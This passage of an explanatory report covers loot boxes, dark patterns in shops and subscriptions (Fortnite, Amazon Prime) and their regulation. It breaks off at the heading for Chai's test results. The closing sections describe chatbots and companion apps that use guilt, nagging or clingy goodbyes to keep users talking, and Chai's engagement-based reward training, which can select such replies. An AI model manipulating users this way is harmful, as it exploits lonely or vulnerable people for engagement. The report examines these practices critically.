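Adopting a safeguard may reduce a free game's sales to its players, just as it may reduce a social network's advertising revenue. Many of those sales are loot boxes, purchases in which chance decides what the buyer gets. The prize may be a footballer for a virtual team, a costume or a stronger weapon. *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) puts the games industry's 2025 revenue at $188.8 billion. More than 55% of it came from mobile games, which mostly earn their money from in-game purchases.

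Loot boxes are very common in phone games. *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) found them in 77 of Britain's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in mid-2021, and *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) found them in 81 of the top 100 in July 2024. Estimates for PC and console games vary with which games are counted. *Better than industry self-regulation*, a study of South Korean games, cites an industry figure of 2–3% of console and PC games and an academic figure of 36% of the most-played games on Steam, a large PC games store.

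Leon Xiao, a researcher at City University of Hong Kong, has led many of the checks on whether firms obey loot-box rules. He also files complaints with regulators and argues for stricter laws, so he isn't neutral. But he usually registers his tests before collecting data and publishes the data afterward, so others can check his counts.

### How a loot box works

Suppose a box costs $3 and has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants. The player needs an average of 1/0.01, or 100, boxes to get it, so the item costs $300 on average. The chance of still not having it after n boxes is 0.99ⁿ.

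| Boxes opened | Money spent | Buyers who still lack the item |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | $207 | 50% |
| 100 | $300 | 37% |
| 200 | $600 | 13% |
| 300 | $900 | 5% |

Earlier failures don't improve the odds. Someone who has spent $300 without success still faces an average of another $300.

Many games therefore guarantee the item after a set number of failures, a feature that players call "pity". If the 100th box always contains the item, the average cost falls to about $190 and nobody pays more than $300. This protects players from the worst losses, but it also gives them a reason to keep buying. After 80 failures, getting the item takes an average of 18 more boxes, which cost about $55. A player who would have refused to pay $190 at the start may sensibly pay another $55 after spending $240.

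Players rarely see a price in dollars when they open a loot box. They buy a bundle of in-game currency and spend it on boxes, so they have to work out the real price themselves. The currency also makes parental controls less effective. On an iPhone, a parent can turn on "Ask to Buy" to approve each payment a child makes. As Xiao and Lund explain, the parent sees a request to buy, say, Green Gems. The child can then spend the gems on loot boxes without another request, because no real money changes hands at that point. Ukie, the British games industry's trade body, has argued that selling loot boxes directly for money would confuse players.

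Meschik and colleagues list other features that loot boxes share with gambling machines, such as near misses and how quickly a player can pay and try again. They also mention industry patents for systems that could change a player's odds or prices based on past spending. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any game uses such systems.

### Who pays

A small share of players does most of the spending. Meschik and colleagues surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19 and found that 10% of players accounted for 61.4% of spending on in-game purchases of all kinds. For loot boxes alone, Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that the top 1% of spenders generated 26.3% of revenue.

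Bad luck would produce some of this concentration even if all players were alike. If everyone in the example above kept buying until they got the item, the unluckiest 10% would account for about 33% of the spending, and the unluckiest 1% for less than 6%. The real top 1% accounts for more than four times that share, so these players must be buying far more boxes than bad luck alone would explain.

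The players who spend the most on loot boxes don't seem to be simply the richest. The Austrian survey found no significant link between spending and family wealth. *Can consumers accurately identify loot boxes and loot box receipts?* summarises research that found that, in almost every income group, the players at greatest risk of gambling harm typically spend the most on loot boxes.

Researchers use questionnaires to test whether loot box spending is linked to problem gambling, which is gambling that people struggle to control and that harms them. *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) reported that players with higher problem gambling scores spent more on loot boxes. In a comparison of only problem gamblers and non-problem gamblers, which left out everyone in between, the difference between the groups accounted for 37.7% of the variation in spending.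 The participants also knew what the survey was about. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019) repeated the survey with 1,172 gamers who did not know its subject, and problem gambling accounted for about 5% of the variation. A meta-analysis found a small to moderate correlation of 0.26.

Most people who buy loot boxes are not problem gamblers. In *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*, buyers had an average problem-gambling score of 2.20, compared with 1.07 for players who bought none. A score of 8 or more on the usual 27-point scale indicates problem gambling. The two groups had almost the same average scores for well-being and psychological distress.

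Loot boxes may lead players to start gambling, or they may attract people who already gamble. To test whether they lead to gambling, researchers follow players who don't gamble and see who starts. *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) used this method with young adults in British Columbia. Those who had spent more on loot boxes spent more on gambling six months later. Spending on items with known contents did not predict later gambling spending once the researchers accounted for loot box spending.

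The evidence that loot boxes led people to start gambling was much weaker. Only 54 non-gamblers completed the follow-up, and seven of them had started gambling. The link was not statistically significant in the new data alone. It gained moderate support when Palmer and colleagues added results from their own larger, earlier study, which provided most of that support. The "non-gamblers" were people who said they didn't currently gamble, and 35 of the original 83 had gambled before. Even a clear result would not prove that loot boxes cause gambling, because some people may be drawn to both, starting with loot boxes and moving to casinos once they are older or richer.

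*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compares players' spending before and after the game *Heroes of the Storm* removed its loot boxes. Problem gamblers spent less afterwards, and spending fell more among those with more severe gambling problems. The result for problem gamblers was no longer statistically significant after one standard correction, so it is suggestive at best. If it holds, the element of chance led these players to spend money in the game that they would not otherwise have spent there.

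Whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them matters less for a firm's incentives than for psychology, because the firm profits from the harm either way. A spending limit that protected those players would reduce the firm's revenue from some of its best customers, while the benefit would barely show up in an average across all players. An AI companion app that sells gifts or extra messages one at a time could similarly come to depend on a few lonely or compulsive users. A flat monthly fee makes this less likely because it caps what each user can pay.

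### The leaked FIFA presentation

Electronic Arts (EA) makes the football series *EA Sports FC*, formerly called *FIFA*. In its Ultimate Team mode, players build a squad with footballers from random packs, which they can buy or earn by playing. EA reported $1.62 billion in net revenue from Ultimate Team modes for the year to March 2021, about 29% of the company's total.

In April 2021, Canada's CBC News reported on a leaked internal presentation about *FIFA 21*. One page read "all roads lead to FUT", referring to the game's Ultimate Team mode, and the document described plans to use messages and incentives to draw players into the mode. EA replied that CBC had sensationalised the material and taken it out of context. The company said it did not push people to spend and most FUT players spent nothing.

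EA did not dispute that the document was real, and it is good evidence that the company wanted to move players into the mode where it sold packs. It is not evidence of an erosion of safeguards, because the published passages contain no mention of a safeguard that EA rejected, and a company may promote its most popular mode because people enjoy it. But EA's point that most players pay nothing is a weak defence, because one would also expect that if a minority of heavy spenders supplied the revenue.

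### Belgium's ban and the Dutch penalty

In most countries, buying a random prize counts as gambling only if the prize is worth real money. Belgian law has no such requirement. In 2018, Belgium's gambling regulator declared that paid loot boxes were illegal gambling and threatened firms with prosecution. In early 2019, EA stopped selling the in-game currency used to buy its loot boxes in Belgium, and some other companies withdrew their games.

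Four years after the announcement, Xiao tested the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium and found that 82 still sold loot boxes. Xiao's *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work* reports that the makers of *Empires & Puzzles* and *Roblox* took action to comply in Belgium within weeks of the press coverage. Compliance was evidently feasible for these companies, but it took bad publicity to make them act after four years of the ban.

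Karhulahti (2022), in *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their "ban"*, recommended the study after peer review but warned against treating the number of top-100 games with loot boxes as proof that the ban had failed. He pointed to Finland, where helmet use among cyclists rose gradually from 35% to 60% under a law that requires helmets but carries no fine. One of the reviewers noted that when a company withdraws its games, those below them move up the rankings even if they gain no customers. The share of loot-box games in the top 100 can therefore stay high while total spending on loot boxes falls.

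Belgium's ban on loot boxes had almost no visible effect on where firms chose to advertise. Xiao, Petrovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games*, searched Meta's public ad archive for 372 games known to contain loot boxes or simulated casinos. They found that 172 had advertised in Belgium and 174 in the neighbouring Netherlands, which had no active rules against loot boxes at the time. Only four had advertised in the Netherlands but not in Belgium. The researchers call the ads "suspected" illegal advertising, and some caution is due, because their list drew partly on studies of other countries and a firm may have removed the loot boxes from its Belgian version.

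The regulator blames a lack of resources. It was set up to supervise casinos and betting shops, and now faces a huge number of apps, many from companies abroad. According to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*, the regulator concluded in December 2024 that a ban was hard to enforce and undesirable, and that it would rather set safety conditions. A month later, a court in Antwerp confirmed in a case against Apple that paid loot boxes were illegal. It referred the case to the EU's highest court, but the parties settled before that court ruled.

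Apple and Google could enforce a ban on loot boxes more easily than a gambling regulator, because they decide which apps their stores carry. But they take a commission on in-app purchases, so removing loot boxes would cost them money too. Anyone trying to ban a feature of companion apps would face the same difficulty, since many of those apps are distributed through the same two stores.

The Dutch regulator ordered EA to change the packs in its football games or pay penalties of up to €10 million. In March 2022 the Netherlands' highest administrative court overturned the decision, ruling that opening packs was part of a wider game of skill and not a separate game of chance. The Dutch government now plans to ban loot boxes, according to Meschik and colleagues.

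### Publishing the odds

China has required games to publish their loot-box odds since 2017. Xiao and colleagues found loot boxes in 91 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there, and found published odds for all but 4.4% of those 91. But only 5.5% displayed the odds automatically on the page where players bought the box. The other games that disclosed odds put them somewhere less prominent, such as behind extra menus or on the game's website.

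The British government left the matter to the industry. In July 2022 it asked firms to regulate themselves and said it would consider legislation if they did not improve protection. Ukie published 11 principles a year later and gave firms until July 2024 to adopt them. Xiao and Lund tested three of the principles on the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games. Among the 81 games with loot boxes in the July 2024 sample,

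- none asked for a parent's consent before selling a loot box to someone under 18;
- 19 (23.5%) disclosed on their store page that they contained loot boxes;
- 7 (8.6%) gave the odds for every loot box the researchers found.

The third figure is much lower than the 64% of games with loot boxes that published odds in mid-2021, but the newer test was strict. A game failed if it gave the odds for four kinds of box and left out a fifth.

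Ukie objected that the test of parental consent ignored Apple's own parental controls. Xiao and Lund reply that those controls existed before the principles, that parents have to switch them on, and that they cover buying gems but not how a child uses them. Their reply is the stronger argument, since a principle that firms already satisfied when it was written would have added nothing.

Xiao and Lund sent their first results to Apple, Ukie and the government in June 2024 and asked them to act on the missing disclosures. Every game that did not comply with the rules before they took effect was still not complying months later. Ukie and the government had both declined the researchers' invitation to say in advance what compliance rate they would consider a success.

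These figures only measure whether firms publish the odds. Xiao and Lund complain that nobody has measured whether players who see the odds spend less, although the industry easily could have. A large publisher could run an A/B test that shows the odds on the purchase page to only some players.

Disclosing the odds will probably have only a small effect, because a player told that the chance of getting an item is 1% still has to work out that 100 boxes at $3 each cost $300 and fail to produce it more than a third of the time. A notice giving the average cost of getting the item in dollars would be more useful and would probably reduce sales more. Laws that require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI have a similar weakness, because a user can know this and still be unable to stop talking to it.

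Enforcement can at least improve compliance. South Korean officials actively enforce a disclosure law, and according to a study of the law, firms complied better than under industry self-regulation.

### Rules for children and cases against particular firms

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, settled a case against the maker of *Genshin Impact*, a role-playing game in which players pay for random draws of characters. The FTC alleged that the company had misled players about the odds and cost of winning rare prizes and had unlawfully collected children's data. The company agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent. It must also disclose its odds and the exchange rates for its in-game currency, and let players buy loot boxes directly with real money, a practice Ukie had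 called confusing. The company said many of the allegations were inaccurate. The settlement does not bind other companies.

Since March 2026, Brazil has banned loot boxes in games aimed at children and teenagers or likely to attract them. Such a ban depends on knowing who is a minor. Only 35 of the 100 games in Xiao and Lund's January 2024 sample asked for the player's age, and none verified the answer. *Coin Master* asked players to confirm that they were over 18 and offered only a "Confirm" button. *Toy Blast*, which Apple's store rated as suitable from age four, turned away players who said they were under 18 but let them enter a different age immediately. Brazil's law also requires age checks stronger than self-declaration for products unsuitable for minors.

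New York's attorney general is trying to apply existing gambling law to loot boxes. In February 2026, she sued Valve, the company that owns Steam, over *Counter-Strike 2*, *Team Fortress 2* and *Dota 2*. *Attorney General Sues Video Game Company, Claiming It Promotes Illegal Gambling* (Hackney, 2026) reports the allegation that these games draw millions of young people into something like a slot machine. Players buy a key for $2.49 plus tax to open a virtual case, according to *New York Attorney General Sues Valve Over Alleged Illegal Loot Box Gambling* (God is Geek, 2026). They can trade what they find on Steam, which makes it easier for the state to argue that the prizes have real value.

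Valve asked the court in May to dismiss the case, arguing that, on the state's reading of the law, a child who reaches into a cereal box for a surprise toy could be committing a crime, according to PC Gamer's *Valve asks New York court to dismiss Counter-Strike lawsuit*. The comparison is weak because items from Valve's loot boxes, unlike cereal-box toys, can resell for hundreds of dollars. The motion appears to still be pending. Players are also suing Valve in federal court in Washington state. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's note *New York and Washington Take on the Final Boss of Loot Boxes*, the two cases should clarify US law unless the parties settle.

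Valve has already changed its games where it had to. In Germany, for example, players can see what is inside a case before they open it. Elsewhere, *Counter-Strike 2* players can choose weekly rewards and avoid the random cases, but the people who most need this alternative may not choose it, as with Instagram's optional settings.

PEGI, which rates games for most of Europe, used to judge mainly content such as violence. Since June it has also considered paid random items and features that encourage people to keep playing, according to RPC's *PEGI updates age ratings and interactive risk criteria for video games* (2026). Engadget's *PEGI ratings for game releases in Europe will be age-restricted* gives the example of *EA Sports FC*, whose rating would rise from 3 to at least 16.

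A higher age rating gives publishers a commercial reason to remove loot boxes, which a disclosure rule does not, because a football game rated 16 is harder to sell to the parents of a ten-year-old. The new criteria apply only to games submitted since June, not to existing ones. They may also have less effect on phones, where loot boxes are very common. Apple's store uses its own age ratings, and an earlier check of Google's store found that 71% of popular games with loot boxes lacked the required warning label.

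## Dark patterns: the experiments, Fortnite and Amazon Prime

In-game currency makes it hard for players to work out what a loot box costs. Firms can confuse customers in a similar way in any shop or app through the wording, layout and order of its screens. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not make if informed and unhurried. The safeguard is a plain design, such as an unticked box, a full price shown at the start, or a working cancel button. A firm weakens this safeguard when it rejects a plain design because it could lower sales or retention.

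### The main kinds

Researchers classify dark patterns in different ways. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) uses a scheme by the design researcher Colin Gray and colleagues, who distinguish nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Several more specific kinds recur in research and court cases.

- Obstruction means making a choice harder than it needs to be. A gym lets people join online but makes them post a letter to leave.
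- Nagging means repeating a request after the user has refused it. An app asks to send notifications every time someone opens it.
- A preselected choice takes effect unless the user notices and changes it. An airline ticks the box for travel insurance in advance.
- Hidden costs appear late, when the buyer has already put in some effort. A ticket seller adds a service fee on the last page.
- Emotional pressure attaches guilt or fear to one of the options. To refuse a newsletter, the reader has to click "No thanks, I prefer to stay uninformed".

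There is no sharp line between these practices and ordinary salesmanship. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reviewed 20 academic papers along with laws and regulatory material, and found no definition or concern common to all of them. Some writers object that users lose money, others that users lose control over their decisions. A firm can partly check whether its own page misleads people by testing it against a plain version. If fewer people sign up on the plain page, some of the extra sign-ups on the original probably came from people who misunderstood it, though the plain page may also have led some people to miss an offer they would have liked.

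### How common they are in online shops

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a program that visited 11,286 English-language shopping sites, put products in the basket and went on to the checkout, saving the text along the way. They grouped similar passages by computer and read through the groups. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the sites (11.1%), and popular sites were more likely to have them. On 183 sites the messages were false, such as a countdown timer for an offer that continued after the time ran out. They also identified 22 companies that sold ready-made dark patterns to shops.

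The true share was almost certainly higher. The program read text, so it missed designs that rely on colour or size, and it never tried to cancel anything. Di Geronimo and colleagues recorded themselves using 240 popular phone apps for ten minutes each and found at least one dark pattern in 95% of the apps. Part of the gap is because they also counted milder designs.

### The sign-up experiment

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested whether dark patterns get people to buy things. They recruited 1,963 American adults, weighted to resemble the online population, for what looked like a survey about privacy. Near the end, the researchers told all the participants that their answers showed a high concern for privacy and offered them an identity-theft protection plan that was free for six months and then cost a monthly fee. Participants believed their own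 money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, but nobody paid anything and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

Luguri and Strahilevitz randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the offer, in an experiment that Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined* also describes. The control version had two plain buttons, one to accept and one to decline. In the mild version, the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". People who chose "Other options" could decline only by stating that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and then had to pick a reason from a list of mostly embarrassing ones.

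The aggressive version also obstructed people who tried to refuse. They had to read up to three pages about identity theft, with a timer that held them on each page for at least ten seconds. They then had to answer a confusingly worded question about whether they were sure they wanted to decline, with "No, cancel" and "Yes" as the options.

| Version | Share who signed up | Compared with control | Average annoyance (1 to 7) |
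|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% | – | 3.0 |
| Mild | 25.8% | 2.3 times | 3.1 |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 3.7 times | 3.9 |

Less educated people were significantly more likely than well-educated people to give in to the mild version. Half the participants saw a fee of $2.99 a month and half saw $8.99, but the price made no detectable difference. Luguri and Strahilevitz then ran a second experiment with nearly 4,000 people and raised the higher fee to $38.99 a month, or about $470 a year. The fee still made no difference to people who saw dark patterns.

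The second experiment also tested each technique separately. Hiding information in small print, asking trick questions and obstructing refusals worked best. Loaded language and claims that other people were signing up worked moderately well. Messages that urged people to act now had no effect, even though countdown timers and low-stock warnings made up a large share of what Mathur and colleagues found on shopping sites. Shops may use these messages because they copy one another, or because urgency works better on people who already want the product.

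Because participants were randomly assigned, the differences in sign-up rates between the groups are effects of the design. The rates themselves aren't forecasts for a real product. Participants had already spent ten minutes on a survey and wanted to finish it, and many would presumably have cancelled during the free months.

### Why mild patterns can earn more

The aggressive version got 161 more sign-ups per thousand people than the mild one, so a firm that counted only sign-ups would choose it. But it also annoyed people, while the mild version left them in about the same mood as the plain one. The University of Chicago Law School calls the mild version insidious because it increased sales with little backlash.

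Suppose each sign-up is worth $30 to a firm, and each visitor is already a customer worth $200 in future business. The aggressive design then brings in $4,830 more per thousand visitors than the mild one. If it also drives away 25 more of those customers, or 2.5%, the firm loses $5,000 and would have done better with the mild design. Luguri and Strahilevitz measured mood, not lost customers, so their results don't give the real figure. A large firm with loyal customers has more to lose from annoying them than a fly-by-night seller, so it would probably favour milder methods.

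Mild dark patterns also do well in A/B tests. Sign-ups rise within days, and a guardrail metric based on complaints doesn't change, because people don't complain about something they haven't noticed agreeing to. Some will find the charge on a bank statement months later, after the test has ended.

### Epic Games: voice chat

Epic Games makes *Fortnite*, a free shooting game that earns its money from in-game purchases. In September 2017, it released the popular version, in which up to 100 players fight until one is left. The game matched children with older strangers and turned on live voice and text chat for everyone by default.

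Epic's user-experience team warned the company's leaders that year that open chat presented "a risk in terms of negative social behavior", according to the FTC's complaint, as quoted in the National Law Review. Staff asked for voice chat to be opt-in, especially because of its effect on children. According to the FTC, Epic resisted changing the default even after reports that players had sexually harassed children. It added a switch for turning voice chat off, but put it where users had trouble finding it.

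Epic began asking players their age about two years after launch. According to the law firm Fenwick, the FTC objected that this did nothing about the millions who had already registered, or about people who played without an account. Popular Science's *‘Fortnite’ owner agrees to $520 million FTC settlement* (2022) reports that Epic turned chat off by default for children and teenagers in September 2022. That was five years after the warnings and three months before the settlement.

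The FTC quotes Epic's own messages, which are good evidence that staff proposed a safeguard and the company delayed it. The reason for the delay is less clear. Playing with friends and strangers is much of Fortnite's appeal, and voice chat probably helps keep people playing, but the FTC cites no forecast of lost players in its announcement like the one Meta's growth team made for private accounts.

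### Epic Games: accidental purchases

The FTC's complaint about purchases gives more evidence of motive. *Fortnite* players could buy a costume with one button press, and the button's function changed from screen to screen. People bought things while trying to wake the game from sleep mode, while a screen was loading, or while trying to look at an item more closely. Until 2018, children could also buy in-game currency with a parent's saved card without further approval.

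The usual safeguard is a second screen that asks the buyer to confirm. According to the complaint, Epic was reluctant to add one because the extra step might lead a fair number of people to reconsider their purchase. That is a commercial objection to what a confirmation is meant to do. The FTC also alleged that Epic used internal tests to make its cancellation and refund features harder to find. A designer who reported that no player in one round of testing had found the refund option asked whether to move it and was told to leave it where it was.

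Epic's employees complained that "huge" numbers of users were paying by mistake, and more than a million customers complained too. The FTC estimated that the unwanted purchases came to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Next TV's *Epic Games Pays Epic Fine for Fortnite-Related Privacy Violations*. When customers disputed a charge with their bank, Epic locked their accounts, which cut them off from everything they had bought.

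In December 2022 Epic agreed to pay $520 million, made up of a $275 million penalty for breaking the children's privacy law and $245 million for refunds. Axios' *Epic Games fined $520 million in FTC's Fortnite privacy case* (2022) describes the penalty as the largest the FTC had ever obtained for a violation of one of its rules. Epic must now keep chat off for children and teenagers unless they or their parents turn it on, and may not charge anyone without clear consent. The $520 million was less than 6% of the more than $9 billion that *Fortnite* brought in during 2018 and 2019.

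Epic replied that no developer makes a game intending to end up in such a case. It said that the laws had not changed but regulators now applied them differently, so long-standing industry practices were no longer enough. It also pointed to changes it had made, including a button that players must hold down to buy, instant cancellation, and refunds without a customer-service request. The defence based on industry practice has some merit for saved payment cards, which many games used. It is weaker for the refund option, because Epic's own tests had shown that players couldn't find it.

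### Amazon Prime: joining and leaving

Prime is Amazon's subscription for faster delivery, video and other services. It costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year in the United States. The FTC began investigating in 2021 and sued in 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled tens of millions of people without proper consent and then made it hard for them to cancel.

Amazon offered shoppers Prime during checkout. A prominent button promised free delivery, while the option to decline was less conspicuous or carried a label such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Shoppers who chose that option were declining a Prime membership, and might still have qualified for free delivery if their order was large enough. The FTC also alleged that some buttons for completing a purchase did not make clear that they started a subscription, and that the price and automatic renewal were easy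 to miss.

Amazon's staff called the Prime cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. It took six clicks across four pages, with fifteen options. IBTimes UK's *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement* reports that members had to turn down special offers and confirm their decision several times. Business Insider reported in 2022, from leaked data, that cancellations had at one point fallen by 14% after Amazon introduced the process. If the monthly cancellation rate stayed 14% lower, the average membership would last about 16% longer without any improvement in the service.

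Amazon could have made Prime easier to cancel in the US sooner, because it had already done so in the EU. After complaints from European consumer groups, it agreed with the European Commission in July 2022 to let members in the EU cancel in two clicks. It did not simplify cancellation for American members until April 2023, shortly before the FTC sued.

### The clearer designs

Amazon employees had been proposing plainer sign-up pages for years. According to Business Insider's documents, the company tried clearer wording, found that fewer people subscribed, and shelved it. The FTC similarly alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed, avoided and even undid changes that would have reduced unwanted enrolment, because those changes hurt the company's results. Staff called the pursuit of subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted enrolment "an unspoken cancer", according to FTC filings quoted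 by California Insider.

If this account is right, Amazon rejected a safeguard after a test showed what it would cost the company, as Instagram did with hidden likes. But some of the people who didn't join when the offer was plainer may have wanted Prime and missed the offer. What people do after joining can help distinguish those who wanted Prime from confused shoppers. The eventual settlement used roughly that test, giving automatic refunds to people who had enrolled through the disputed pages and then hardly used Prime's benefits.

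Amazon never had to answer the allegation about withdrawn designs before a jury. On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that the company had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on online subscriptions, by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The trial on the remaining claims began on 22 September and ended in a settlement within the week, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Chun's ruling is strong evidence that the sign-up process was unlawful, but it doesn't show why Amazon kept it.

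Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion to customers. Automatic refunds go up to $51 each, or between three and four months of Prime fees, and PBS reports that more than 30 million other customers may be able to claim. Amazon must provide a clear button for declining Prime and a simple way to cancel. Two executives whom the FTC had sued as individuals pay nothing but must obey the order for three years. Amazon took in about $44 billion from subscriptions worldwide in 2024, so the $2.5 billion settlement equals roughly three weeks of that revenue.

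The company admitted no wrongdoing. *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion* (Smith, 2025) quotes its statement that "Amazon and our executives have always followed the law" and reports a spokesman's comment that the company works "incredibly hard" to make joining and leaving simple. The claim to have always followed the law is hard to reconcile with Chun's ruling eight days earlier.

### American law after "click to cancel"

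In October 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have made cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. The rule applied to negative option billing, which *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a seller treating a customer's silence as consent to a charge. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect.

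The court ruled against the FTC because the agency had not published a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, as it must for any rule that affects the economy by more than $100 million a year. The judges did not say that such a rule was beyond the agency's powers, so the FTC can try again, but it has not yet brought a replacement into force. Bode (2026), a critic of the decision, blames a court full of Trump appointees who sided with gyms, marketers and insurers.

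States and cities have filled part of the gap with their own laws, and *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US* (Williams, 2026) finds widespread public support for them. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required firms to make cancelling as easy as joining (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). A national firm may find it cheaper to give everyone the simpler process than to maintain two, though Amazon kept separate processes for Europe and the United States for nine months.

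The FTC can still use ROSCA, which requires "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges, and it won the Amazon settlement under that law two months after losing the rule. But that case took four years from investigation to payment. With a specific rule, firms would know in advance that a four-page cancellation process is illegal.

### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the EU's 2005 law on unfair commercial practices. As a regulation, it would apply directly in all 27 member states, and the Commission could enforce some of it centrally, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would apply 12 months after it enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have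 yet to take positions, so the text may change a good deal.

Article 10 of the proposal would ban traders from designing or running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. An annex would ban ten specific designs in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. Examples in *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) include false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Free trials could not become paid plans unless the customer actively accepted, and customers could cancel online in a few clicks. The proposal would also ban paid loot boxes for under-18s and require games to let adults disable them. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

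Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to put "addictive design" in their operative provisions. In most cases, however, the firm would only have to let users turn these features off.

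The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly because this would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written on behalf of a digital-rights group, criticises that choice and notes that 58% of the consultation's respondents who wanted EU action preferred an opt-in. Those respondents are not a random sample, and a better argument against relying on an off switch is that people seldom use one, as Instagram found when it made hiding like counts optional.

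Lawyers also disagree about who counts as vulnerable. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal worries about the threshold, because the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Someone who is lonely or tired late at night may be easier to persuade without coming near that standard.

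### What carries over to a conversation

A chatbot app also has a subscription page, a settings menu and a cancellation process, where the company can copy anything that Amazon or Epic did. The conversation itself has no direct equivalent of preselected boxes, faint links or badly placed buttons, because these depend on a fixed layout that people skim. The nearest thing to *Fortnite*'s accidental purchases would be a shopping assistant that treated a vague "sure" as an order.

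A chatbot could use emotional pressure, nagging and trick questions, or leave out costs, through words alone. It could recommend a free month without mentioning the renewal, or respond to a cancellation request with repeated questions. Pressure may also work better in conversation than on a button, because the user may have been talking to the same character for months. Researchers have already documented companion apps that use guilt to delay users who say goodbye, and have built tests for dark patterns in language models.

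Dark patterns are harder for outsiders to find in chatbots than in online shops. Mathur and colleagues could survey 11,000 shops because a shop shows much the same text to every visitor. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, and usually only the user and the firm can see it. A chatbot can also adapt to the person, and Luguri and Strahilevitz's results on education suggest that some people would be much easier targets than others.

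A dark pattern can also arise without anyone designing it. If a firm trains a model on signals of whether users stay, the model may learn to ask an inviting question whenever someone is about to leave. The FTC could quote Epic's internal messages because someone there chose where to put the refund option and a colleague objected in writing. For a pattern learned in training, investigators would have to look at the training target and the test results. A ban on interfaces likely to manipulate people, like the one in Article 10, suits this situation better than a law that requires proof of intent, provided that courts accept a generated reply as part of an interface.

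Conversation also lets users ask what a subscription costs and when it renews, or tell the chatbot to cancel it, which Amazon's shoppers could not do. An AI agent from another company could click through a four-page cancellation process like Amazon's Iliad for them. Each firm decides whether its own chatbot answers such requests plainly, and it could use an A/B test to measure how many subscribers it would lose by doing so.

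## The companion apps Replika and Chai

In 2023 Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, published a method for training chatbots on data about whether users keep talking. Companion apps have a strong commercial reason to do this. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) write in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that sessions on these apps can be as long as those on gaming platforms, but that the apps lose many users over time.

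### How Chai trained on engagement

Chai's users talk to characters that play friends, mentors or fictional people. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) explains how the company made these characters more engaging.

1. Chai took GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels and other literature. Training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.
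2. It collected 50 million excerpts from users' conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and labelled the replies by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply got a 1 if the user wrote back and a 0 if the conversation ended there. In another, it got a 0 if the user pressed a button to ask for a different reply.
3. It trained a reward model, a much smaller language model, to predict these labels. The reward model read the recent conversation and a possible reply, and estimated the probability that the label would be 1.
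4. When a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies. The reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

Other developers paid people to rank replies, which is slow and expensive. Chai's users supplied labels for free by using the app.

The simplest labels give a reply a 1 if the conversation continues and a 0 if it ends, which is a poor guide to whether the conversation should have continued. When a user says good night and the character answers "Sleep well", that answer will usually get a 0, while "Wait, I have something to tell you" is more likely to get a 1. A reply to someone in despair also gets a 1 if the person keeps writing, whatever effect the reply had on them.

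Choosing among several replies can also make a rare behavior common. Suppose the chatbot produces a clingy goodbye one time in ten, and the reward model always scores it above the alternatives. Users would then see a clingy goodbye whenever at least one candidate is clingy, which would happen 34% of the time with four candidates (1 − 0.9⁴) and 81% of the time with 16.

### What Chai's tests found

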